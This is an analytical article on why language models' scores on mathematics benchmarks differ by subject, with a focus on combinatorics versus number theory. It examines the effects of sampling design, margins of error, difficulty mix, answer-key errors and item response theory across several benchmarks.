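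All 15 models tested on Omni-MATH scored lowest in discrete mathematics, out of seven subjects. Gao and colleagues suspect that it is scarce in training data. Reasoning models widened the gap with number theory. From GPT-4o to o1-mini, the failure rate fell by almost half in number theory, but only by about a quarter in discrete mathematics.

The gap is even wider on the hard half of OlymMATH. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B solved between 27% and 39% of the problems in each of the other three subjects but 6% in combinatorics. In combinatorics, voting raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 27.5% to 36% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 6% to 4%.

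The hard half has only 25 problems in each subject. If the 25 combinatorics problems are a random draw from all those that Sun and colleagues could have chosen, Gemini's score of 27.5% is uncertain by about nine points. Its gap of 31.5 points to number theory is still more than twice what chance in the selection of problems would typically produce. All eleven models scored lowest in combinatorics, but these are not eleven independent pieces of evidence, because the models all faced the same 25 problems and an unusually hard set would have lowered every score.

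The gap is smaller on MathNet, which has far more problems. Discrete mathematics was the lowest-scoring subject for eight of the 14 models, and geometry was lowest for the other six. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in the two subjects are one point apart, which is within the margin of error, and both are seven or eight points below its number theory score.

Models did poorly on geometry in MathNet, but it was Gemini 2.5 Pro's best subject on the hard problems in OlymMATH. The difference probably comes from the choice of problems. OlymMATH rewrites geometry problems as text and leaves out any that need a figure. Its geometry category also includes many solid and analytic geometry problems, which can often be solved with coordinates and algebra. MathNet keeps problems with diagrams, showing the diagrams to models that accept images and giving the others a description in words.

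Models show a similar weakness in combinatorics on university-level proofs, though its size varies greatly between them. In *QEDBENCH*, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 72.7% of the combinatorics problems, its lowest score in any field, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 27.3% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 9.1%. Gemini did better in graph theory, the study of networks of points and links, passing 89.5% of problems, but Claude did worse, passing 15.8%. These percentages could come from as few as 11 combinatorics problems and 19 in graph theory, so individual scores are unreliable. Even so, scores can differ greatly between neighbouring fields grouped under a single label such as "discrete mathematics".

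### Where number theory stands

On the easy half of OlymMATH, ten of the eleven models scored highest in number theory. DeepSeek's R1 solved 94% of the number theory problems and 61% of the combinatorics problems. However, the easy half has only 13 number theory problems, so each one changes a model's score in that subject by almost eight percentage points.

The hard half has 25 number theory problems, and the ranking of subjects there depends on the model. Number theory was o3-mini's best subject by 20 points, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points lower on it than on algebra and 16 points lower than on geometry. Both models faced the same problems, so the difference can't come from the problems' difficulty alone, and what a model learned in training must matter too.

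The Putnam-like set has even fewer number theory problems, six out of 96. Averaged over the six models, solutions to these problems earned 6.6 points out of ten, compared with 6.4 for the whole set. With so few problems, going from no marks to full marks on one of them would raise a model's number theory average by 1.7 points. More than half of the set is analysis, which had the lowest average at 5.9. Bieganowski and colleagues suspect that models lost marks there by using numerical approximations without justifying them, even when the final answer was right. If so, a test that checked only answers would have ranked analysis higher.

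SKYLENAGE has the clearest sign that models struggle with number theory. Of the ten items in its reasoning set with the lowest average accuracy, six are labelled algebra, three number theory and none combinatorics. These counts depend on how many items of each subject the set contains, so they are a poor guide to average performance. Two of the ten items are only 20 characters long, and about half of those characters are digits. Alibaba attributes failures on short items full of digits to arithmetic slips.

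GPT-5's scores on SKYLENAGE go against the usual ranking of subjects. In the reasoning set, it solved 92.9% of the combinatorics items and 81.0% of the number theory items. In the contest set, it solved 58.3% of the combinatorics items, 40.0% of the number theory items, and 44.0% of all items. The combinatorics percentages could be based on as few as 14 reasoning items, with 13 solved, and 12 contest items, with 7 solved. An item with several subject labels counts in full towards each, so one solved problem can raise the scores for two subjects.

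### What the category names cover

Some of the disagreement comes from categories that share a name but hold different kinds of problems. In the 2026 results on MATH, algebra was the second-best subject and intermediate algebra the second worst, so a benchmark that combined them would have put algebra somewhere in the middle. Xu and colleagues found models weakest in abstract algebra, which is a university subject about structures such as groups and is distinct from school algebra.

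The differences are larger for combinatorics. One counting problem in MATH, which needs a little care and one standard formula, asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. He can take two yellow marbles, which is one group, or two marbles of different colours, which gives six more, so the answer is 7.

*ComBench* (2026) is a set of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems. They often call for a construction, such as placing eight rooks along the diagonal of a chessboard, and no standard formula produces one.

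The homework problems in UGMathBench are closer to the problem about Tom's marbles. A program generates three versions of each one by changing the numbers but not the method of solution. On average, models solved all three versions of over 30% of the combinatorics problems, compared with less than 10% of the problems in the three weakest subjects. Xu and colleagues' findings don't contradict the olympiad results, since models may apply counting formulas well and still be poor at inventing constructions.

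Alibaba's categories separate combinatorics from graph theory and probability. On the contest set, GPT-5 scored 58.3% in combinatorics and 40.7% in graph theory. Omni-MATH and MathNet would count many of the graph theory problems as discrete mathematics, along with combinatorics, and the combined score would be lower than the score for combinatorics alone.

Bieganowski and colleagues left out combinatorics and geometry because they wanted each problem to have a formal version in Lean. OlymMATH has a separate section of 150 problems in Lean, and only 14 of them are combinatorics. Tests built around formal proofs therefore tend to contain little combinatorics, which is often models' weakest subject, and this may inflate the models' overall scores.

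### Who assigns the labels

Human experts sorted the OlymMATH problems into subjects, but GPT-4o sorted those in Omni-MATH. Random mistakes by GPT-4o would make the subjects look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the problems labelled discrete mathematics really belonged to subjects in which o1-mini solves 62%, its true score in discrete mathematics would be about 32%, not 38%, and the gap would be larger than the one in the table.

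Systematic mistakes could have the opposite effect. GPT-4o may have put routine counting problems under applied mathematics, as it did with combinations in its sample classification, which would have left the harder ones in discrete mathematics. o1-mini's 60.5% score on applied mathematics is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since that category also includes other material. But combinatorics also had the lowest score on OlymMATH, where people chose the labels, so GPT-4o's sorting can't be the whole explanation.

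### Guessed answers

Models may have more chances to guess the final answer in some subjects than in others. Sun and colleagues found that o3-mini solved one optimisation problem by assuming that two sides were equal, without showing why the best case had to be symmetrical. On another problem, a model made a similar assumption and answered 3,081 when the correct answer was 2,625. To make guessing harder, the researchers changed problems with several answers to require a single number, such as the sum of all the answers, so a model that finds only some of them gets no credit.

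Alibaba found similar cases. In a maze problem, some models gave the correct final position but listed moves that the rules did not allow. It is hard to say how often this happens, and Sun and colleagues did not measure it.

Guessing probably doesn't explain why number theory ranks well. MathNet graded whole solutions, which had to be nearly complete to count, and number theory still came second for 13 of the 14 models. One weakness is that GPT-5 judged the solutions, including its own, but this is unlikely to have favoured number theory for so many different models.

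Formal proofs rule out guessing, and the results for number theory are much worse in this format. Sun and colleagues gave the 150 Lean problems to three models that specialise in formal proof, with 32 attempts per problem. All three were small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best, Kimina Prover, proved 8 of the 15 geometry problems, 9 of the 79 in algebra, 3 of the 42 in number theory and 1 of the 14 in combinatorics. The other two proved no combinatorics problems. The researchers think the geometry score was so high because many geometry problems turn into algebra. The scores reflect how hard each subject is to write in Lean as well as the reasoning involved.

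### Access to a computer

Like the AIME question about sums of cubes, one OlymMATH number theory problem is much easier with a program. It asks for the remainder when the sum of C(2016 × 1234, 2016k), for every k from 0 to 1234, is divided by 2017², where the binomial coefficient C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r objects from n. Solving it by hand takes a clever argument about remainders, but a program can work out each coefficient from the previous one, keeping only what it needs for the remainder, and finish in about 2.5 million steps.

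Programs also prevent the arithmetic errors that Alibaba noticed. On its reasoning set, the errors of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b nearly doubled as the share of digits in a problem rose, while GPT-5's increased by about 18%. Number theory problems often contain large numbers, so a calculator would probably help more there than in most subjects. A program can help in combinatorics when it can check every case, but many olympiad problems have infinitely many cases.

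Testers differ on whether models can use tools. Dekoninck and colleagues allowed none on their final-answer research questions until August 2026, when they began letting models use Python and the mathematics software SageMath without internet access. They also changed how they choose questions that month, so the change in scores can't show how much the tools helped. Number theory was the worst subject for Evstafev's ten models even though they wrote programs.

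### Rankings that recur

The best models score so high on some contests that their results no longer show which subjects are hardest for them. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level computer science, lists a MathArena score of 98.5% for GPT-5.5 on the February 2026 HMMT tournament. That is about one wrong answer in 66, too few errors to compare four subjects.

In April 2026, accuracy on MathNet's harder mix of problems still varied by subject. The gap between a model's strongest and weakest subjects was 19 points for GPT-5 but only nine for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model. Stronger models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, have since appeared, and the gaps on these problems have probably narrowed further.

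The most consistent result is that models score higher in number theory than in combinatorics. This held in all 40 comparisons from Omni-MATH, OlymMATH and MathNet, one for each model in each test. Only GPT-5's results on SKYLENAGE clearly reverse the order, and they are based on a few dozen problems at most. Every model in Omni-MATH and MathNet also scored higher in algebra than in number theory. In OlymMATH, eight of the eleven models scored higher in algebra on the hard problems, but ten of the eleven scored higher in number theory on the easy ones.

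Number theory does not consistently rank last across these tests. Geometry's rank also varies, from close to the top in OlymMATH to close to the bottom in MathNet and Omni-MATH.

None of the tests in these comparisons makes its problems equally difficult in every subject. If the olympiad combinatorics problems in a collection are harder for people than the algebra problems, models should do worse on them even without any special weakness in combinatorics. Finding the same ranking in more collections doesn't rule out this composition effect, because combinatorics problems may well be harder at every olympiad.

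## How stratified sampling changes the measured gaps

Stratified sampling is the usual protection against a composition effect. The tester sorts the problems into strata, such as level 5 number theory, and draws a fixed number from each. Evstafev did this with the MATH benchmark, so his study is the most direct source for the claim that models are weak in number theory. His method removes one cause of false gaps between subjects, but it leaves few problems in each stratum.

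### How the mix of problems creates a gap

Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones in both algebra and number theory. If 80% of the algebra problems are easy, its algebra score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. If only 20% of the number theory problems are easy, its number theory score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%. The scores differ by 30 points even though the model is equally accurate in both subjects at each level of difficulty.

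The mix of easy and hard problems can even reverse the order of two subjects. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy and 45% of hard number theory problems, five points more than in algebra at both levels. If 80% of the number theory problems are hard and 80% of the algebra problems are easy, the model scores 55% in number theory and 80% in algebra.

With equal numbers of easy and hard problems in each subject, the false gap disappears. In the first example, the model scores 65% in both subjects. In the second, it scores five points higher in number theory, which reflects its real advantage there.

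The mix of difficulties still affects the overall gap when the real gap varies with difficulty. If a model is equally accurate in two subjects on easy problems but 20 points behind in one of them on hard problems, the overall gap is 4 points when a fifth of the problems in each subject are hard and 16 points when four fifths are. Both figures are correct for their own mix, so scores for each combination of subject and difficulty are more informative than one overall gap.

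### The 945-problem study

Evstafev's sample has 27 problems in each of 35 subject-level cells, or 135 per subject and 189 per level. He does not say how he picked the 27 in each cell, or whether any come from MATH's training problems, which developers are free to train on.

The ten models included Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each had two minutes to write a Python program that printed the answer, and the program had one minute to run. If the program failed with an error, the model received the error message and could try again, up to ten times per problem.

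Another model, Mistral Large, compared the printed output with the stored answer and marked it from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced it. Marks of 4 and 5 counted as correct, and an answer with a rounding error could get a 4. If the stored answer was √241, a program that printed 15.52 could pass. This leniency probably raises scores in geometry and precalculus, where many answers contain square roots or fractions, more than in number theory, where most answers are whole numbers, and this could partly explain number theory's low ranking.

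GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 83.7%, and Codestral Mamba lowest, at 49.2%. Every model did worse as the difficulty level rose. Thirty of the 945 problems (3.17%) were not solved by any model.

Evstafev suggests that the differences between subjects come from the models' architecture. His experiment can't show this, because the models also differed in their training data. He also reports that the weakness in number theory appears across architectures, which the problems or the training data could explain at least as well.

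### Where the wider claim comes from

In the background section of his paper, Evstafev states that models often struggle with "combinatorics and modular arithmetic" and cites one reference. He lists its authors as "Pan, Z., et al.", but the title is that of a paper by Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024), *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students*. They tested models on 25 combinatorics problems, each written in five versions, on topics such as permutations, combinations and arrangements of objects. Because the set covers only combinatorics, it provides no evidence about modular arithmetic and can't show that combinatorics is harder for models than algebra or geometry.

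A second reference in the same section is also wrong. Evstafev writes that GPT-4's accuracy drops by 23% on level 5 problems and cites the 2021 paper that introduced MATH, but that paper tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until 2023.

The two mistakes don't affect Evstafev's own measurements, but they mean that his paper has new data supporting only the number theory half of the claim. Anyone who cites it on combinatorics is relying on a study of 25 problems.

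### Equal shares and random draws

Evstafev's design uses equal allocation, in which every stratum contributes the same number of problems. With proportional allocation, each stratum contributes according to its share of the full collection. A simple random sample roughly matches those shares on average, though any one sample can contain too many problems from some strata and too few from others.

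MATH's subjects differ greatly in size. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) lists the number of test problems in each subject and the number that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got wrong. It gives 564 problems for precalculus, but the test set has 5,000 problems and the other subjects account for all but 546, so 564 is probably a typo for 546.

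| Subject | Test problems | Share of test set | Expected in a random 500 | Wrong answers | Wrong answers as % of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1,187 | 23.7% | 119 | 41 | 3.5% |
| Intermediate algebra | 903 | 18.1% | 90 | 132 | 14.6% |
| Prealgebra | 871 | 17.4% | 87 | 76 | 8.7% |
| Precalculus | 546 | 10.9% | 55 | 53 | 9.7% |
| Number theory | 540 | 10.8% | 54 | 84 | 15.6% |
| Geometry | 479 | 9.6% | 48 | 124 | 25.9% |
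| Counting and probability | 474 | 9.5% | 47 | 73 | 15.4% |
| All | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 583 | 11.7% |

The three algebra subjects make up 59% of the test set but 43% of Evstafev's sample, where each subject has a seventh of the problems. Level 5 problems make up 20% of his sample but 26% of the test set, where Epoch AI counts 1,324 of them.

The table also shows why raw failure counts mislead. Llama 3.3 70B got more intermediate algebra problems wrong than any other kind, but only because there are 903 of them. Its error rate was highest in geometry.

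The best-known random sample of MATH is MATH-500, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team was training a model to judge solutions one step at a time, which required people to label the steps of many solutions. They had started to label several solutions to the same training problem and worried that the model would overfit the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set. They chose the remaining 500 uniformly at random and found that their mix of subjects and levels was close to that of the full test set.

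In 2023, OpenAI released solutions to most of the full MATH test set, with each step labeled good or bad. A model trained on those labels has already seen those problems when it is tested on the full set. MATH-500 avoids this leak, but its problems have also been online since 2021.

A random sample of 500 problems is large enough for an overall score but small for scoring individual subjects. About 54 of the problems would be number theory, and only about 14 of those would be level 5 if level 5 were as common in number theory as in the whole test set.

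Small random samples can leave a stratum almost empty. *Findings of MEGA* (2025) used 60 random MATH problems, a number that student evaluators could manage. The sample had 2 problems from level 1, 11 from level 2, 19 from level 3, 12 from level 4 and 16 from level 5. It was designed for a margin of error of 11 points on the overall score at 90% confidence, but at level 1 a model could only score 0, 50 or 100%. Equal allocation would have given 12 problems per level, which is still too few for a useful comparison.

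### Weighting the strata

A tester can still use a stratified sample to estimate the score on the whole test set. The method is to multiply the accuracy in each stratum by that stratum's share of the target population, and add up the results:

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + … + W_H p̂_H

Here H is the number of strata, p̂ₕ is the accuracy measured in stratum h, and Wₕ is the stratum's share of the population.

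Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems at levels 1 to 4 and 50% at level 5. With Evstafev's mix of levels, it scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%. With the test set's own shares, it scores 0.735 × 80 + 0.265 × 50, or about 72%, which is two points lower.

The variance of the reweighted score measures how much it would change from one random sample to another. The samples from different strata are independent, so the variance is a sum:

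Var(p̂) = W₁²p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + … + W_H²p̂_H(1 − p̂_H)/n_H

where nₕ is the number of problems sampled from stratum h. In the example, levels 1 to 4 have 756 problems and level 5 has 189. The variance is 0.735² × 0.8 × 0.2/756 + 0.265² × 0.5 × 0.5/189, or about 0.00021. Its square root, the standard error, is 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the estimate is 72% plus or minus about 3 points. Level 5 accounts for 45% of the variance, although it has only a fifth of the problems.

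Equal allocation makes the overall estimate slightly less precise. If a model were equally accurate in every subject, an estimate from Evstafev's 945 problems, weighted by the subjects' true shares, would be about as precise as one from a random sample of 838. But equal allocation also makes the estimates for smaller subjects more precise. Counting and probability, for example, has 135 problems instead of the roughly 90 in a random sample of the same size.

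To estimate the overall score accurately, a tester should take more problems from larger strata and from those with accuracy close to 50%, where results vary most. For two strata of equal size, one with 50% accuracy and one with 95%, the ideal sample has about 2.3 times as many problems from the first. Evstafev's sample has as many problems at level 1, where models make few mistakes, as at level 5. This is better for comparing levels than for estimating the overall score.

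The real effects of reweighting are also small. Giving all seven subjects the same weight would raise Llama 3.3 70B's error rate on MATH from 11.7% to 13.3%. Cutting level 5 to a fifth of the problems, with no other change, would lower it to 10.8%, because the model got 21.3% of the level 5 problems wrong and 8.2% of the rest. Evstafev's sample combines both changes, so their effects partly cancel out.

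Differences in method matter far more than the sample mix. *MATH 500*, a test by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, uses its own prompt on 500 MATH problems and doesn't ask for programs. GPT-4o mini scored 72.6% on it and Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.4%, compared with 83.7% and 63.3% under Evstafev's conditions. The sample mix can explain only a few points of these differences, so most of the rest must come from Evstafev's use of programs, retries and more lenient marking.

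### How precise the subject scores are

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n random problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows the resulting 95% margins for a model whose measured accuracy is 60%.

| Score | Problems | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One subject at one level, Evstafev | 27 | ±18 points |
| Number theory in a random 500 | 54 | ±13 points |
| One subject, Evstafev | 135 | ±8 points |
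| One level, Evstafev | 189 | ±7 points |
| All problems, Evstafev | 945 | ±3 points |

The margin of error is larger for a difference between two scores than for a single score, because both scores are uncertain. In Evstafev's sample, it is about 12 points for two subjects and 26 points for two cells. The drop of 10 to 32 points between levels 1 and 5 is still reliable, because it appears in all ten models and results on the easier benchmarks are consistent with it.

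The ranking of subjects is less certain. If a model were exactly 60% accurate in all seven subjects, samples of 135 problems per subject would still put its best and worst subjects about 11 points apart on average by chance, and number theory would come last one time in seven.

As with OlymMATH, agreement between the models adds little evidence, because all ten attempted the same 135 number theory problems. Halving the margin of error to four points would take four times as many problems, or all 540 number theory problems in the MATH test set.

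Yoshida and colleagues used the whole test set. Llama 3.3 70B got 25.9% of the geometry problems wrong and 15.6% of the number theory problems, almost the same rate as in counting and probability. The margins of error are about four percentage points for geometry and three for number theory, so the gap between them is too wide to be due to chance.

Yoshida and colleagues calculated these error rates after excluding every problem where the model reached its 1,024-token limit before giving an answer. They don't say how many they excluded, but Vals AI measured 73.4% accuracy for a version of the same model, well below the 88.3% that these error counts imply. Subjects with long solutions probably lost the most problems, which would make them look easier than they are.

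Geometry's last place may also have less to do with reasoning than it seems. MATH problems describe their diagrams in drawing code, and 69 of the model's failures involved misreading a figure, table or graph. If all 69 were geometry problems, geometry's error rate without them would be around 11%, lower than number theory's. The true rate without these failures is probably between 11% and the measured rate.

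Testing many differences at once makes chance findings likely. Seven subjects form 21 pairs, so comparing every pair for ten models takes 210 tests. Even if no model had a stronger or weaker subject, about ten of these tests would show a difference at the usual 5% false positive rate.

Evstafev's other experiment has this problem. He had Llama 3.1 8B regenerate its output token by token to see whether its answers would improve. Overall accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.1%, a gain of about eight problems. He found the improvement in algebra and at level 1, with no benefit or a small loss elsewhere. With seven subjects and five levels to check, a change that did nothing could easily produce a pattern like that. Testers can avoid this problem by naming the comparison of interest before looking at the results, or by requiring stronger evidence when they make many comparisons.

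### Levels that are not equal

MATH's levels rank problems only within each subject, so the gap between number theory and algebra in Evstafev's sample may still exist simply because level 3 number theory is harder than level 3 algebra.

A level 5 algebra problem that Yoshida and colleagues print as an example shows how easy MATH's top level can be. A car travels 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road, averaging 45 miles per hour for the round trip. The task is to find its speed on the way back. The round trip takes 240/45 = 5⅓ hours and the outward leg takes 2, so the return takes 3⅓ hours, at 36 miles per hour.

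A modular arithmetic problem that Lightman and colleagues use as an example is much harder for models. It asks for the odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Adding 1 to t(t + 2) gives (t + 1)², which must leave a remainder of 2. Since 5² = 25 leaves 2, t + 1 is either 5 or 23 − 5 = 18, so t is 4 or 17, and the odd one is 17. A version of GPT-4 solved the problem in only 5.8% of its attempts.

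The two problems show how much problems in one benchmark can differ, but two are too few to establish that number theory is harder than algebra at each level.

### Scores close to 0 or 100%

If a model solves all the problems in two subjects, or none of them, its accuracy can't show a gap between the subjects. Llama 3.3 70B made no errors on the level 1 problems in algebra and number theory, so those results don't show which subject is harder for it.

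Small cells hide differences well before accuracy reaches 100%. A model that solves 99% of the problems in one subject and 97% in another makes three times as many errors in the second. With 27 problems per subject, it would get a perfect score 76% of the time in the first and 44% in the second, so it would often get a perfect score in both.

The standard error formula is also unreliable here. It gives zero for a perfect score, even though a model that solves all 27 problems in a cell could still have a true error rate of about 10%.

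Vals AI stopped running new models on its 500 MATH problems because scores had saturated. The highest score on its list in January 2026 was Gemini 3 Pro's 96.4%, or 18 wrong answers. That is about one error for every two of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Stratifying a saturated benchmark therefore produces scores near 100% with no meaningful gaps to compare.

### Problems chosen because models failed them

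When a benchmark is saturated, researchers often keep only the problems that a particular model got wrong, which changes the mix of subjects. A test made from Llama 3.3 70B's 583 errors on the MATH test set would be 21% geometry and 7% algebra, compared with 10% and 24% in the full set. Stratifying the new test would even out the number of problems per subject, but each stratum would still contain only problems that Llama got wrong.

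Selecting problems that a model failed also exaggerates progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and a tester keeps only the 50 or so that it fails on one attempt. The model's score on the new test, based on that attempt, is 0%. An equally good second model would solve about half of the remaining problems, and so would the first model on a second attempt.

Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026) openly selected problems this way in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, while looking for better ways to collect correct solutions as training material. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one attempt at each problem, with the model always choosing the most probable next token, and kept the problems it failed. The model then made 512 more attempts at each of those problems, choosing tokens with some randomness.

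The researchers sorted the problems into eight groups by how many of the model's 512 attempts at each one succeeded. In the easiest group, the model succeeded at least 135 times, or more than a quarter of the time, on problems it had failed at first. In the hardest group it never succeeded. When the researchers later compared ways of finding solutions, ordinary repeated attempts scored zero on the hardest group because they had used the same 512 attempts to define it. They acknowledge this and add that a fair comparison on that group would need a separate set of attempts.

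Even 512 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6%. Likewise, the models in Evstafev's study may have a small chance of solving the 30 problems that all ten failed.

### Wrong answer keys

When the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem loses the point. This lowers scores more on hard problems, because fewer people can check the answers. If 5% of the stored answers at level 5 were wrong, a model that correctly solves 80% of those problems would score about 76%. If all the level 1 answers were correct, the measured drop between the two levels would be four points too large. Drawing the same number of problems from each level does not fix this.

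MATH's answer key seems fairly reliable. Yoshida and colleagues read all 583 of Llama 3.3 70B's answers that were marked wrong and found 15 (2.6%) where the dataset was wrong or the model's answer was acceptable, for example because it differed only in a unit. This share should rise as models improve, since better models make fewer real mistakes and the faulty keys stay the same.

Errors are much more common in research-level problems. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems in four tiers, from undergraduate difficulty to research. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The company corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which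 left 338.

The errors were about as common in the hardest tier as in the others. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, or 38%, and 128 of the 300 in Tiers 1 to 3, or 43%. But it had to remove a larger share of the Tier 4 problems, seven of the 50 compared with five of the other 300.

Scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's news digest summary, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. That makes sense if the faulty answer keys had lowered every strong model's score by about the same amount. Faulty keys can still distort the gaps between subjects, because if they are concentrated in one subject, all the models lose points there.

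### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response theory, the method from exam design that the *RIDE* study applied to 35 models, handles some of these problems better than a table of percentages. It places solvers and problems on a single scale. In the simplest version, a solver with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher. Statistical software estimates abilities and difficulties together, by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which problems. This keeps a problem that only strong models attempted from looking easy just because most of them solved it.

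The scale also makes gaps near 100% comparable with gaps in the middle. Suppose the move from level 1 to level 5 adds 1.2 units of difficulty for every model. A model that starts at 95% falls to 85%, and one that starts at 60% falls to 31%. These drops of 10 and 29 points nearly span the range of 10 to 32 points that Evstafev found, even though difficulty affects both models in the same way. His range is therefore weak evidence that difficulty affects some models more than others.

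The method needs many solvers with a wide range of ability. Ten models would give only ten results per problem, far too few to estimate each problem's difficulty well. For the 30 problems that no model solved, the simple version of the method gives no finite estimate, because a higher difficulty always fits the failures better.

Its most serious limitation for comparing subjects is that it can't distinguish difficult problems from a weakness shared by the solvers when all the solvers are models. If every model were bad at number theory because of how it was trained, the software would rate the number theory problems as difficult and report no weakness. The simpler approach of Lightman and colleagues, who sorted MATH problems into five difficulty groups by how often their own model solved them, has the same limitation.

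If the solvers included people, the software could look for problems that models fail more often than people with the same overall ability, a pattern exam designers call differential item functioning. A subject with many such problems would be a real weakness for models. This requires a record of how individual people answered each problem, but MATH supplies only a level from 1 to 5.

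## Subject gaps at matched difficulty

The best available check on whether subject matters apart from difficulty is IMO-AnswerBench, the set of 400 short-answer olympiad problems on which GPT-5 scored 65.6%. Luong and colleagues picked 100 problems in each of the four olympiad subjects and sorted them into four difficulty bands. Number theory and combinatorics have almost the same mix of bands, so if a model does much worse in one of them, the reason can't simply be that the subject had more hard problems.

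### What difficulty alone would predict

The pre-IMO band contains problems for middle school students and olympiad beginners. The easy, medium and hard bands correspond to the three pairs of problem positions on the IMO, though the hard band also includes problems beyond olympiad level.

| Subject | Pre-IMO | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score of an imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 11 | 46 | 32 | 11 | 75% |
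| Geometry | 13 | 44 | 32 | 11 | 76% |
| Number theory | 2 | 20 | 31 | 47 | 60% |
| Combinatorics | 4 | 19 | 31 | 46 | 61% |

The last column gives the scores of a hypothetical model that solves 95% of pre-IMO problems, 85% of easy ones, 65% of medium ones and 45% of hard ones, whatever the subject. Its algebra score is 0.11 × 95 + 0.46 × 85 + 0.32 × 65 + 0.11 × 45, or about 75%.

The near-tie between number theory and combinatorics holds for any solve rates that fall with difficulty, not only those invented ones. Combinatorics has two more pre-IMO problems than number theory, one fewer easy problem and one fewer hard problem. If a model solves fractions a, b and d of the pre-IMO, easy and hard problems, its combinatorics score is 2a − b − d points higher than its number theory score. This difference is between 0 and 2 points when accuracy falls with difficulty, so a model affected only by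 difficulty would do equally well in both subjects or very slightly better in combinatorics.

### The actual scores

The table shows eight of the 13 systems that Luong and colleagues tested in August and September 2025. Each score is an average over eight runs, except for the two Deep Think systems, which had one run each. The last row is the unreleased version of Deep Think that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO.

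| System | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 |
| o3 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.9 | 74.8 | 71.2 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 74.3 | 77.1 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 78.0 | 83.0 | 77.0 | 49.0 |
| Grok 4 | 75.5 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 55.9 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |

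The imaginary model averages 68% over the whole benchmark, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its algebra and geometry scores are within two points of Gemini's. But its combinatorics score is 13 points higher than Gemini's, and its number theory score is 17 points lower.

All 13 systems did worse in combinatorics than in number theory, and for ten of them the gap was between 22 and 29 points. GPT-5's gap was 25 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of problems.

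The gap between combinatorics and algebra is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25 points lower in combinatorics, and the imaginary model scores 14 or 15 points lower just because the problems are harder. A model whose accuracy fell more steeply, with rates of 99, 92, 70 and 25%, would score 78% in algebra and 55% in combinatorics, so difficulty could account for nearly all of the gap. But that model would score only 54% in number theory, where Gemini scored 77%. No set of rates that falls with difficulty can produce Gemini's scores in both combinatorics and number theory.

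These models were strong in number theory relative to human ratings of difficulty. Ten of the 13 systems scored higher in number theory than in algebra, and DeepSeek's R1 scored the same in both, although 47 of the number theory problems are hard, compared with 11 of the algebra problems.

One possible reason is that human ratings count knowledge as part of difficulty. Chen lists standard results with the lowest rating that a problem relying on each one should get. The minimum is 10 for lifting the exponent, a rule for how many times a prime divides certain differences of powers, and 20 for quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about which numbers leave the same remainders as squares. A problem that takes one line for someone who knows the theorem still gets at least the minimum rating, because many students don't know it. These theorems appear many times in models' training data. Chen's list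 has eight entries for number theory and only a few for combinatorics, so knowing the literature probably helps less in combinatorics.

Models are much less accurate on combinatorics than on number theory, even when people consider the problems equally hard. The comparison is relative because the difficulty bands have no natural zero, so it can't show whether models are unusually good at number theory or unusually bad at everything else.

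Models' high scores in geometry may not carry over to olympiad geometry in general. Most olympiad geometry problems require a proof, and short-answer benchmarks have to favour problems about angles and lengths.

### Why the strongest system looks different

The gold-medal system scored only nine points lower in combinatorics than in number theory, and for the first time both were clearly below algebra and geometry. This pattern is much closer to what difficulty alone predicts. A stronger hypothetical model, with rates of 97, 92, 79 and 64%, would score about 85% in algebra and geometry and 75% in the other two subjects. The system's actual scores are all within about six points of these. With 100 problems per subject and a single run, the margin of error on the nine-point gap is about 12 points, so the system may have no special weakness in combinatorics.

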